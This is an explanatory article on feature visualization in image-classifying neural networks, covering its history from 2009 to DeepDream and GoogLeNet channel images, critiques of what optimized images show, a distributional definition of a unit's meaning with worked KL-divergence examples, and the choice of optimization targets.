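# Feature Visualization in Neural Networks: Making the Images, Defining What They Show, and Testing Them

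## What feature visualization is and where it came from

Feature visualization is a method for studying the inner workings of a neural network, usually one that classifies photographs. A researcher picks one small part of the network and uses a computer to make an image that activates that part as strongly as possible. The computer starts from random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time to increase the response. If the finished image is covered in fur, the part presumably has something to do with fur.

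Feature visualization dates from 2009, and researchers still use it in 2026, but they disagree about what its images are supposed to show. Most of the arguments about the method are about this question.

### One network as an example

Many of the classic images come from one network, GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and trained it on about 1.2 million labelled examples from ImageNet, a large public image collection. They won that year's ImageNet classification contest by averaging the predictions of seven such networks. The correct label was missing from the top five guesses for only 6.67 percent of the images.

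GoogLeNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, represented as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. These numbers pass through 22 layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products and passes on the sums. Most of the layers are convolutional, meaning that a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and does the same calculation at every position. Negative sums become zero. The last layer produces one number for each of the 1,000 categories, and a final step converts these into probabilities.

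Most of the layers are in nine blocks, named 3a to 5b. Each block applies filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs. A block is two layers deep, but people who study the network call it a layer, so for simplicity each block is called a layer here too.

Layer 4a, for example, has 512 filters, and each produces a number at every point of a 14-by-14 grid laid over the image. A neuron is one filter at one of those 196 points, so 4a has 100,352 neurons. A channel is one filter at all 196 points. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given image, and a channel's activation is usually the average over the grid. Researchers often use "neuron" loosely to mean a channel. "Unit" is the safer word because it covers a neuron, a channel, one of the 1,000 class outputs or anything else in the network that a researcher might single out.

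The last concept is the gradient, a list of the rates at which one number would change if each of many other numbers rose slightly. To train a network, a program computes how the network's error would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Feature visualization uses the same calculus, but it keeps the weights fixed and computes how one unit's activation would change with each of the 150,528 pixel values.

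### The basic idea

Write $s(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit when the input is the image $x$. Feature visualization looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, s(x),$$

the image for which the activation is highest. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the problem in this form and named the procedure activation maximization. They added one condition, that the image have a fixed overall size $\|x\| = \rho$, where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

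A unit in the very first layer shows why the condition is there. Before any negative values become zero, its activation is just a weighted sum of the pixels, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with $w$ the filter and $b$ a constant. Without a limit on size there is no best image, because turning up the contrast of a good image always makes it better. With the limit, the sum is largest when $x$ points in the same direction as $w$, so

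$$x^* = \rho \, \frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The image that most activates a first-layer filter is a picture of the filter itself. Researchers already printed first-layer filters as pictures, and activation maximization extends this practice to layers where the weights no longer correspond to pixels and can't be printed that way.

No formula gives the answer for those deeper units, so the computer has to search for it by gradient ascent, which may get stuck at a lower local maximum. Without a constraint, the image usually fills with fine-grained noise, so every practical method adds one.

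### Two methods that people confuse with it

Attribution methods start from a given input and estimate which parts of it influenced the network's response. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the result is a map laid over the photograph, which might be bright around the dog's head. Feature visualization needs no photograph, and its result concerns the unit in general. The two have sometimes shared a name. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, noted that the literature had used many names for attribution, including "feature visualization". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, presented both optimized images of whole classes and saliency maps, which are a kind of attribution.

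Dataset examples are a closer alternative to feature visualization. The researcher runs a large collection of existing images through the network and keeps the ones that activate the unit most. The images are real, but *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists several problems with the method. Every unit needs a pass over the whole collection, which may not contain the most informative image. Looking at only the top nine images, a common practice, can reveal one kind of thing the unit responds to and miss the rest. A photograph also contains several things that might activate the unit. If it shows a bird on a branch, the researcher can't tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch was responsible.

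In principle, an optimized image avoids the bird-and-branch problem because optimization separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. This was Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's main argument for optimizing. They also conceded that dataset examples are much more varied and can be picked from the whole range of activations, weak and middling as well as strong. Optimization normally produces a single extreme case.

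*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a study of a model that predicts human brain activity, shows how extreme optimized images can be. An image optimized for the model's version of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, activated it about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The paper warns against concluding that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The optimized image is far more extreme than a typical stimulus for that region, such as a photograph of a face.

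### From the cat's cortex to DeepDream

Neuroscientists were looking for such stimuli, which they call a cell's preferred stimuli because they make it fire most, long before artificial neural networks were developed enough to be worth inspecting. The best-known discovery of one was an accident. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed light and dark spots to a cat and got no response from neurons in its visual cortex. In 1958, several hours into recording from one cell, they inserted a glass slide with another black dot into the apparatus, and the cell "went off like a machine gun" over the loudspeaker. It was responding to the thin moving shadow cast by the edge of the slide, not to the dot, and it responded to lines at hardly any other angle.

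Hubel and Wiesel could not calculate which stimulus the cell would respond to most strongly. They had to present the right one, which they did by luck. In an artificial network, the gradient is available for any unit, so a computer can use it to build the stimulus.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of small three-layer network. The training images were either handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, or patches of natural scenes, 12 pixels square. They ran the search for each unit from nine random starting images and were surprised that most led to roughly the same picture. In the third layer, the pictures for some units trained on digits looked like half-formed digits, and those for some units trained on natural scenes showed corners. They also fed each unit's best image back into the network, recorded how the other units responded, and found that an image mostly excited its own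 unit.

These images were tiny. With natural patches enlarged to 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single answer. The paper said it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a high-layer unit as images grew larger, but expressed hope for convolutional networks.

In *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from noise and optimized images for whole categories such as "banana". This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs, and then recognizable bananas appeared. The most instructive images were those for "dumbbell", which showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without someone holding it, but they reported no test of this. An accuracy score would not reveal this sort of fault.

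The same post described a variant that became far more famous. It starts from an ordinary photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer, rather than a single unit, already responds to. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each pass makes it look more like one, until a detailed bird appears. Google released the code under the name DeepDream, and Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the small art movement around it. DeepDream is weak as a research tool because a layer of GoogLeNet contains hundreds of channels, and an image that excites all of them at once is not evidence about any one of them.

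Feature visualization and neuroscience now borrow from each other. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated a system that builds images to strongly activate neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. Its search method needs no gradient, since none is available from a living brain. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, still describe highly activating images as hypotheses about what a neuron encodes. They note that a single neuron might respond robustly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge, so naming a neuron after the image that activates it most could mislead.

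### What the 2017 images appeared to show

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert went back to individual units, working mostly with channels. They combined several known ways of suppressing noise and got images much clearer than most earlier ones. They then published a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet's nine main layers, several thousand in all. Google Research's announcement, *Feature Visualization* (2017), described a progression from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects, with each stage building on the one before. The accompanying picture ends with whole objects.

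The online appendix, *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, goes through the layers one at a time, starting at layer 3a, which comes after the edge detectors.

| Layer | What the images appear to show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | Small local textures, repeated like tiles | |
| 4a | More complex patterns and the first parts of objects | Bookshelves, dog eyes |
| 4b | Recognizable parts, with some surroundings | Billiard balls, trees against sky and ground |
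| 4c | Things in their usual setting | Palm trees, wheels, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | More specific parts; the first channels that mix unrelated things | Dog snouts, snake heads |
| 4e | Particular animal species, and things that look alike | Turtle shells, sombreros together with satellite dishes |
| 5a | Specific objects, in images that are harder to read | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
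| 5b | Mostly "nonsensical collages" | |

The images for early layers repeat the same small pattern everywhere because each neuron there responds to only a small area of the input, and the procedure maximizes the average activation over all positions.

This account of layers progressing from edges to objects has been very influential, and the images from the middle layers are quite convincing. But the progression does not hold in layer 5b, the last one before the classifier, where one might expect the clearest objects. According to the appendix, its neurons do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. The labels are also people's interpretations of the images, and those people knew what they expected to find. Mordvintsev and colleagues had described the progression from edges to whole objects as established knowledge two years earlier, and Erhan and colleagues wrote in 2009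 that their results confirmed intuitions they already had. These points don't disprove the progression, but they do mean that the images were less independent confirmation of it than they appeared to be.

### Why people cared

A network like GoogLeNet has nearly seven million weights and comes with no explanation of what they do. Its designers can measure how often it is right, but they can't tell from that whether it recognizes a fork by its tines or by the plate next to it. Feature visualization offered a way to investigate what the network responds to, and it took little enough computation to use on every channel.

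Some researchers hoped to use feature visualization for much more than debugging. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying a network as a biologist studies cells, by identifying what each unit detects and then tracing through the weights how later units are built from earlier ones, such as a car detector from wheel and window detectors. They offered this as speculation and acknowledged that the field was divided. Many researchers doubted that units stand for anything meaningful, and some papers had argued that vision networks respond mainly to texture.

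Feature visualization became evidence in that dispute. *Zoom In* argues that it establishes a causal link, because everything in the image is there to make the unit fire more. The link holds for that image, but the unit may respond to something different in ordinary photographs. *Zoom In* therefore pairs the optimized images with dataset examples. For its best-studied case, a family of units that detect curves, it gives seven separate arguments, only one of which is feature visualization.

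### Four terms

A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. For example, according to Olah and colleagues, channel 55 of layer 4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A single image optimized for such a unit may show only one of the things it responds to.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is called an SAE feature, and the hope is that each will stand for one thing. Activation maximization works on SAE features much as it does on channels. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applied it to SAE features from a convolutional network.

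A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list using information from all the others. It has no stack of sliding filters like GoogLeNet's, so researchers have to decide again what to count as a unit.

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns to do this by training on real images with noise added. Researchers study the units inside these models and also use the models to keep optimized images looking natural.

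## Stating what the image is supposed to tell

Feature visualization has an exact procedure but no agreed goal. Under the 2009 formula, the best image is the one with the highest activation $s(x)$. By that standard, the fine-grained noise that an unconstrained search produces is a good answer, because it activates the unit very strongly. Researchers reject it and add constraints until the image looks like something recognizable, but their choice of constraints affects what it looks like. They evidently want something other than the highest activation, but they have seldom written down what that is.

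### Four claims about one picture

Suppose the optimized image for a channel is full of dog snouts. A researcher could draw at least four conclusions from it, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest conclusion is that snouts like these excite the unit more than anything else does. Erhan and colleagues' formula expresses this claim, as does the neuroscientists' term "preferred stimulus". To support it, a researcher has to show that the image excites the unit more than alternatives such as the highest-scoring photographs in a large collection and the results of searches from other starting points. This is easy to check, but the check can't settle the claim, because gradient ascent can always miss an image that excites the unit more.

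A stronger claim is that snouts cause the unit to respond. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied on this kind of claim when they argued that optimization separates causes from things that merely occur alongside them, and *Zoom In* relied on it again in 2020. The natural test is to paint the snouts out of some photographs, paste them into others, and check whether the activation falls in the first group and rises in the second. The optimized image can't replace this test, because it contains colours, curves and textures as well as snouts, and the unit may need only some of them.

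Many readers probably take away a third claim, that the unit responds to snouts in ordinary photographs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) define a unit's meaning by such responses in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, and other researchers define understanding a unit as being able to predict its responses. Under either definition, the evidence must come from photographs that were not used to make the image, including ones that activate the unit weakly or not at all.

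Finally, the researcher might conclude that the unit helps the network recognize dogs. *Zoom In* made claims of this sort, for instance about its car detector. An optimized image shows only what activates a unit. To find out what later layers do with the unit's output, the researcher has to follow the weights forward, or switch the unit off and see which classifications change.

One of these claims can easily be true of a unit while another is false. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) recorded how strongly the "Siberian husky" output of an ImageNet classifier responded to each photograph in a test collection. This output's role is known, because the classifier's designers assigned it to huskies. Yet the photograph that activated it most belonged to the category "dogsled" and showed several dogs. Snowy backgrounds also activated it strongly, which suggests that the network may use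 snow as a cue.

Zhou and colleagues generated images for one SAE feature at a range of activations. The images with lower activations mostly showed green, court-like surfaces with painted lines, often without a ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings began to vary. Anyone who saw only the strongest image would call this a tennis ball feature, which correctly describes what activates it most but leaves out the courts.

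The same researchers also generated images that had to both activate a particular SAE feature and match a text description of a great white shark. The four images they present have activations between 16.1 and 17.7, but their content changes drastically as the pressure to match the text increases. When the researchers replaced the text with a reference picture, the images came to resemble that picture while the activation stayed about the same. So strong activation is fairly weak evidence that a unit represents what the image shows.

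### What the name covers

The terminology makes these claims harder to distinguish. Researchers once used "feature visualization" for attribution too, and they still disagree about whether it includes dataset examples. Bykov and colleagues count both photographs and synthetic images as products of activation maximization, and reserve "feature visualization" for the 2017 technique. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, discuss searching a dataset under the heading of feature visualization and treat activation maximization as a separate approach.

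Photographs and synthetic images fail in different ways, so a reader who learns that "feature visualization" passed or failed a test needs to know which kind of image the researchers used.

Bykov and colleagues choose the photographs by dividing the collection into equal blocks and taking the one with the strongest response from each, instead of the strongest few overall. They do this partly because a single top image can mislead. This gives a sample of strong responses, and the block size controls how extreme they are.

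### Methods before problems

Feature visualization lacks a stated goal. Several recent papers make the same criticism of explainable AI, the wider field of methods for explaining what machine-learning models do.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position* (July 2026) that researchers in the field have developed methods before deciding what the methods are for or how to judge them. They used a language model to answer a fixed list of questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11 percent contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve and only 11 percent included a study with human users. In a smaller sample from the 2025 meeting of CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, no paper had a formal definition. The language model recorded what papers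 claimed, not whether the claims were sound, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 88 percent of a sample of only 25. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between 77 and 11 percent is too large for this to matter much.

They also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, of whom 34 had used methods that explain a model after training. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight expected them to be correct because the explanations matched what they already believed. Eighteen people chose a method partly for its ease of use or good documentation, and 10 partly for its rigorous research backing. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately.

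The survey is better evidence about explainable AI in general than about feature visualization. Twenty-four respondents had used attribution, but only four had used mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts, which usually includes feature visualization. Moshkovitz and colleagues also acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. They aim their criticism mainly at methods that are supposed to help someone do something, and largely exempt research on a model's internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding. Whether the criticism applies to feature visualization therefore depends on how it is used. It applies, for example, when a company inspects images to find faults in a classifier.

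In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a common practice in which researchers first design an algorithm, then apply it to a few chosen datasets and models and present the results as evidence that it is useful. In effect, the method defines the problem it solves. They give the example of LIME, a popular attribution method. Its inventors never specified which parts of an input it should highlight, so nobody can say when it is wrong.

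In their simplest example, a model has to predict $y$ from two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $x_1 = y - x_2$ and $x_2$ is independent of $y$. The best prediction is $x_1 + x_2$, which equals $y$ exactly. It gives both measurements the same weight, although $x_2$ alone carries no information about $y$ and only cancels a disturbance in $x_1$. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list many popular attribution methods that mark suppressors as important, so a reader may mistake $x_2$ for a sign of $y$.

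Their examples concern attribution, but the same arithmetic applies to activation maximization. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, the optimized input is proportional to the weights, so for $x_1 + x_2$ it contains both measurements in equal amounts. Suppose instead that a unit detects a bright object by subtracting the brightness of the background to correct for lighting. Its optimized image would show a bright object against a dark background, even if the object is no more common against dark backgrounds than light ones. The image would correctly show what activates the unit most, but it would be misleading about what the unit detects.

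In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) regard an explanation as a summary of a complicated function, just as the mean summarizes a complicated distribution in one number. A summary has an interpretation only if it captures some intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. Scientists regularly misread the p-value even though it has a precise meaning, and a summary without an agreed meaning is likely to cause more confusion.

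They briefly extend the argument to research on networks' internals, where they also judge a summary by which specific questions someone can answer with it. They doubt that benchmarks can supply the missing interpretation. Nobody would run a benchmark to decide whether the mean or the median is the better statistic, because the two are useful for different things. Seen this way, an optimized image is a kind of maximum. A city's record high temperature is also a maximum, and it is a valid statistic but a poor guide to the city's usual weather.

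### Can the definitions wait?

One could reply that exploratory science often starts without definitions. Hubel and Wiesel did not define an edge detector before a glass slide activated one. In deep learning, too, working methods came long before the theory, much of which is still missing. If researchers had to agree on what an explanation is before offering any, they might wait decades.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider and reject this reply. They argue that deep learning could do without a theory because everyone could see whether a new method predicted better than the old one. Explainable AI has no such signal, so more methods are likely to add to the confusion. They want a goal clear enough that an experiment could show a method failing to meet it, but they don't insist on theorems or call for a halt to new methods.

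For feature visualization, both sides are partly right. Researchers can try to increase a unit's activation, but noise increases it too, so activation can't serve as the signal of progress that deep learning had. But Hubel and Wiesel had no benchmark either. They could present the line again at a different angle and listen to the cell, and a researcher can test a network even more easily. Someone who guesses from an image that a unit detects snouts can quickly run a thousand photographs of snouts through the network. An image can therefore suggest a hypothesis even if researchers don't agree on what such images mean in general. They need a definition when they offer the image itself as evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues list this practice among the common pitfalls as "visualization as validation".

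### A unit's meaning as a change in what images are likely

Zhou and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt at a definition so far. They start from $p(x)$, the probability distribution over natural images (ordinary photographs). In their view, explaining a unit means describing how this distribution changes when one asks for images that activate the unit. The explanation is therefore a new distribution, $q(x)$, and the pictures people look at are samples from it.

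They place two demands on $q$. It should favour images that activate the unit, which they call faithfulness, and it should stay close to $p$ so that people can still make sense of the samples, which they call interpretability. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $q$ puts more weight on images that are rare under $p$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For continuous images, an integral replaces the sum.

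The answer depends on how one states the demand for activation. A hard threshold requires every image in $q$ to have an activation above some level $m$. Write $E$ for the set of images that qualify, $p(E)$ for their total probability, and $p_E(x) = p(x)/p(E)$ for the natural distribution restricted to $E$. For any $q$ that uses only images in $E$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|p_E) - \log p(E).$$

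The last term does not depend on $q$, and the first reaches its minimum, zero, when $q = p_E$. The optimal $q$ therefore excludes every image below the threshold and keeps the rest in their natural proportions, which is an idealized version of dataset examples.

A soft constraint requires only that the average activation under $q$ reach $m$. To find the solution, define a tilted version of the natural distribution,

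$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For any $q$ at all, substituting this definition into the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ is the average activation under $q$. If $q$ meets the requirement, this average is at least $m$, so the divergence is at least $\beta m - \log Z$. Now choose $\beta$ so that $q_\beta$ itself has an average of exactly $m$. Then $q_\beta$ reaches this minimum and no other distribution does. Tilting discards nothing. It multiplies each image's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the activation, and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger tilt.

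Suppose, for example, that a unit's activation is 0 on the 90 percent of photographs that have nothing to do with tennis, 2 on the 9 percent that show an empty tennis court, and 4 on the 1 percent that show a tennis ball.

| | Activation | Natural $p$ | Only activations above 1 | Tilted, $\beta = 1.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tennis | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Empty court | 2 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
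| Ball | 4 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Mean activation | | 0.22 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Divergence from $p$ | | 0 | 2.30 nats | 1.51 nats |

The threshold keeps a tenth of all photographs, so its divergence is $\log(1/0.10) = 2.30$. For the tilt, the three weights before normalization are 0.90, $0.09\,e^{2.4} = 0.99$ and $0.01\,e^{4.8} = 1.22$. They sum to $Z = 3.11$, so the divergence is $1.20 \times 2.2 - \log 3.11 = 1.51$. The tilted distribution reaches the same average activation and stays closer to natural photographs.

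Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds in general, which follows almost directly from their definition of the tilted distribution as the closest one to $p$ with the required average. Whether closeness to $p$ makes an explanation good remains open. In the tennis example, 29 percent of the tilted samples do not activate the unit at all, and a person who saw them mixed in with the courts and balls might well prefer the hard threshold.

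### Two faults of a hard threshold

The case against the threshold does not rest on divergence alone. One fault that Zhou and colleagues identify is boundary bias. Strong activations are usually rare, so most of the images that pass a threshold only just pass it. In the example, empty courts make up 90 percent of what the threshold keeps, but only 45 percent of the tilted images with activations above 1. More generally, if $f$ is the density of activations among natural images, the share of surviving images within a small distance $\delta$ above the threshold is roughly

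$$\frac{f(m)}{P(s > m)}\,\delta.$$

Tilting reduces this share because it gives more weight to images further above the threshold.

Boundary bias is a problem when people sample at random from everything above a threshold, but less so when they look at the top nine photographs, a common practice that tends to err in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a search through a finite collection often returns a few extreme cases that represent the unit badly.

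The other fault is threshold instability. If the threshold in the example rises from 1 to 2, the empty courts are excluded and the unit seems to be about tennis balls alone. The divergence of the old distribution from the new one is infinite, because the old one includes images that the new one excludes. By contrast, raising $\beta$ from 1.20 to 1.25 changes each of the three probabilities by at most four percentage points.

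The infinite divergence can come from a very small difference, because KL divergence becomes infinite whenever one distribution excludes anything that the other allows. Zhou and colleagues also use total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They tested both approaches on an artificial problem with points on a plane instead of images, and measured how far each distribution moved when they raised the required average activation slightly. At the highest of three settings, the threshold distribution moved by 0.035 and the tilted one by 0.019. At the lowest, the figures were 0.017 and 0.013. So the threshold is less stable, but by a factor of about two at most in this test.

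Activation maximization also fits this scheme. With a penalty $R(x)$ for unnatural images, it searches for the image that maximizes $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. That image is the most probable point of a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$, so the penalty amounts to an unstated assumption about what images are like. In high dimensions, the most probable point can be nothing like a typical sample. Suppose each of GoogLeNet's 150,528 input values is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The most probable image is flat grey, with every value at zero, but nearly all samples look like static and lie about 388 units away from it.

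### Drawing the images

Drawing pictures from the tilted distribution requires a sampler and a stand-in for $p(x)$, which nobody knows exactly. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as the stand-in. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, starts from noise and removes it step by step as usual. At each step, the diffusion model estimates what the finished picture will look like. The program runs this estimate through the network under study, computes how the unit's activation changes with each value of the current noisy image, and nudges the image in the direction that raises the activation. The strength of the nudge corresponds to $\beta$. The procedure needs no new training, so it is practical for thousands of units.

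EnergyDPS samples only approximately from the tilted distribution. Exact sampling would require a correction at every noise level that nobody can compute, so EnergyDPS uses the nudge instead. The proof in the paper covers the exact version. In practice, the researchers also turn the nudge off whenever the activation passes a preset cap that the formula does not include.

They tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a large vision model that learned from images without labels. They trained a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, on one of the model's middle layers and picked 100 features at random from those with high activations. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO, a form of activation maximization, and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce strongly activating images. They tuned all three methods to reach about the same activation as the four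 ImageNet photographs that activated each feature most strongly.

Two automatic measures, QualiCLIP and NRQM, scored the quality of the images. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept, without knowing which method had produced the set.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
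| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Mean of the four human raters | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, which is encouraging, although one person scored it only slightly above MACO (2.90 to 2.77). The human means here are calculated from the four individual scores. The paper's summary gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which doesn't match those scores and reverses the order of the two weaker methods. The MACO baseline may not be the published method, because the appendix describes direct optimization of pixels and does not mention the fixed frequency magnitudes that give MACO its name.

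A more serious gap is that the raters never scored dataset examples, so the study provides no evidence that the generated images are clearer than the four photographs the researchers used to set the activation level. The ratings also measure only whether people see a common concept in the images. A set of images could score 4 for clarity and still give a false idea of when the feature activates.

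Zhou and colleagues report several limits. Their sampler took 96 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, twice as long as MACO. The result also depends on the diffusion model that stands in for $p(x)$. When they used one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. Samples with high activations are also not especially close to natural images. For one feature, as the average activation rose from 6 to 16, a measure of the distance between sets of images rose from 30 to 65, compared with 0.3 for two sets generated without a nudge.

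They also concede that a preference for natural images may hide part of what a network does. If a unit responds most strongly to a pattern that hardly ever occurs in photographs, $p(x)$ is close to zero for images containing that pattern, and even a strong tilt may never produce samples that include it. The samples would instead show whichever natural-looking images activate the unit most, and a person could not tell from them that anything was missing.

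## Choosing the unit and the number of images

Every definition so far takes the activation $s(x)$ as given, but a researcher first has to decide what $s$ measures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any scalar function of the network's input, meaning anything that gives one number per image. The table lists the usual choices in an image classifier, where $h_{p,i}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$ in some layer.

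| Target | Quantity to maximize | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $h_{p,i}$ | What excites this filter at this one place? |
| Channel | Average of $h_{p,i}$ over positions | What excites this filter anywhere? |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{p,i} h_{p,i}^2$ | What does the layer already pick up in this picture? |
| Class score | $S_c$ | What counts as evidence for the class? |
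| Class probability | $P_c$ | What makes the network choose this class over the others? |
| Direction | $\sum_i v_i h_{p,i}$, averaged over positions | What excites this weighted mix of channels? |
| SAE feature | The feature's activation | What excites this item of the learned dictionary? |

The neuron and channel targets use the same filter. A neuron's image has content only in the neuron's receptive field, while a channel's image can fill with repeats of a pattern.

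The layer target squares each activation, which explains why DeepDream exaggerates whatever is already in a photograph. The slope of $h^2$ is $2h$, so an activation of 4 influences the next change to the pixels four times as much as an activation of 1, other things being equal.

### Scores and probabilities

The final step of a classifier, called softmax, turns the class scores $S_c$ into probabilities:

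$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

Suppose all 1,000 scores are 0, so that each class has a probability of 0.1 percent. If an image lowers the other 999 scores to −10 and leaves the husky score at 0, the probability of a husky rises to 96 percent. Yet the image contains no more evidence of a husky than before. The gradient shows the same thing:

$$\nabla \log P_c = (1-P_c)\,\nabla S_c - \sum_{j \neq c} P_j\,\nabla S_j.$$

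The first term adds evidence for the husky class, and the second removes evidence for the other classes. The weights in the second term add up to $1-P_c$, so the search gives the two terms equal weight.

For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximized the score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, with a penalty on the image's size. They got less distinct pictures when they maximized the probability instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better images from scores, but they weren't sure that suppression was the reason. Softmax may make the search harder. However, a reformulation that usually makes such searches easier did not help, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

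The score also has a drawback, because evidence for one class can also be evidence for another. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, optimized images for the "grocery store" score of a variant of AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier. The network's top label was "custard apple" for one of these images and "fig" for another, with "grocery store" second for both. The probability is the right target for studying what makes the network decide on a class, though it needs stronger constraints to give a readable image.

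### Three channels that one image misdescribes

Whatever the target, a single optimized image may show only part of what excites it. *Feature Visualization* has three good examples from GoogLeNet.

The researchers concluded that channel 143 of layer 4a responds mostly to the texture of fur after they generated several different images for it. The ordinary image shows eyes and edges that curve downwards, so one might guess that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. But some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curve upwards. Photographs broadly confirmed the researchers' conclusion, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the channel.

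Channel 9 of layer 5a responds to balls. One image suggests one kind of ball, and a varied set shows several.

For channel 55 of layer 4e, the varied set shows cats, foxes and cars, which no single description covers. The researchers took such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. The later list in *Zoom In* includes cat legs but not foxes, so the list isn't settled even for this well-studied example.

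### The diversity term

To get these varied sets, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images at once and added a reward for being different. They borrowed the measure of difference from artistic style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p h_{p,i}\,h_{p,j},$$

which records how strongly channels $i$ and $j$ are active at the same positions. It then writes each matrix out as one long list of numbers, $\mathrm{vec}(G)$, and compares the lists for every pair of images $a$ and $b$:

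$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}.$$

Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists are proportional. The search maximizes $C$ together with the unit's activation on all the images.

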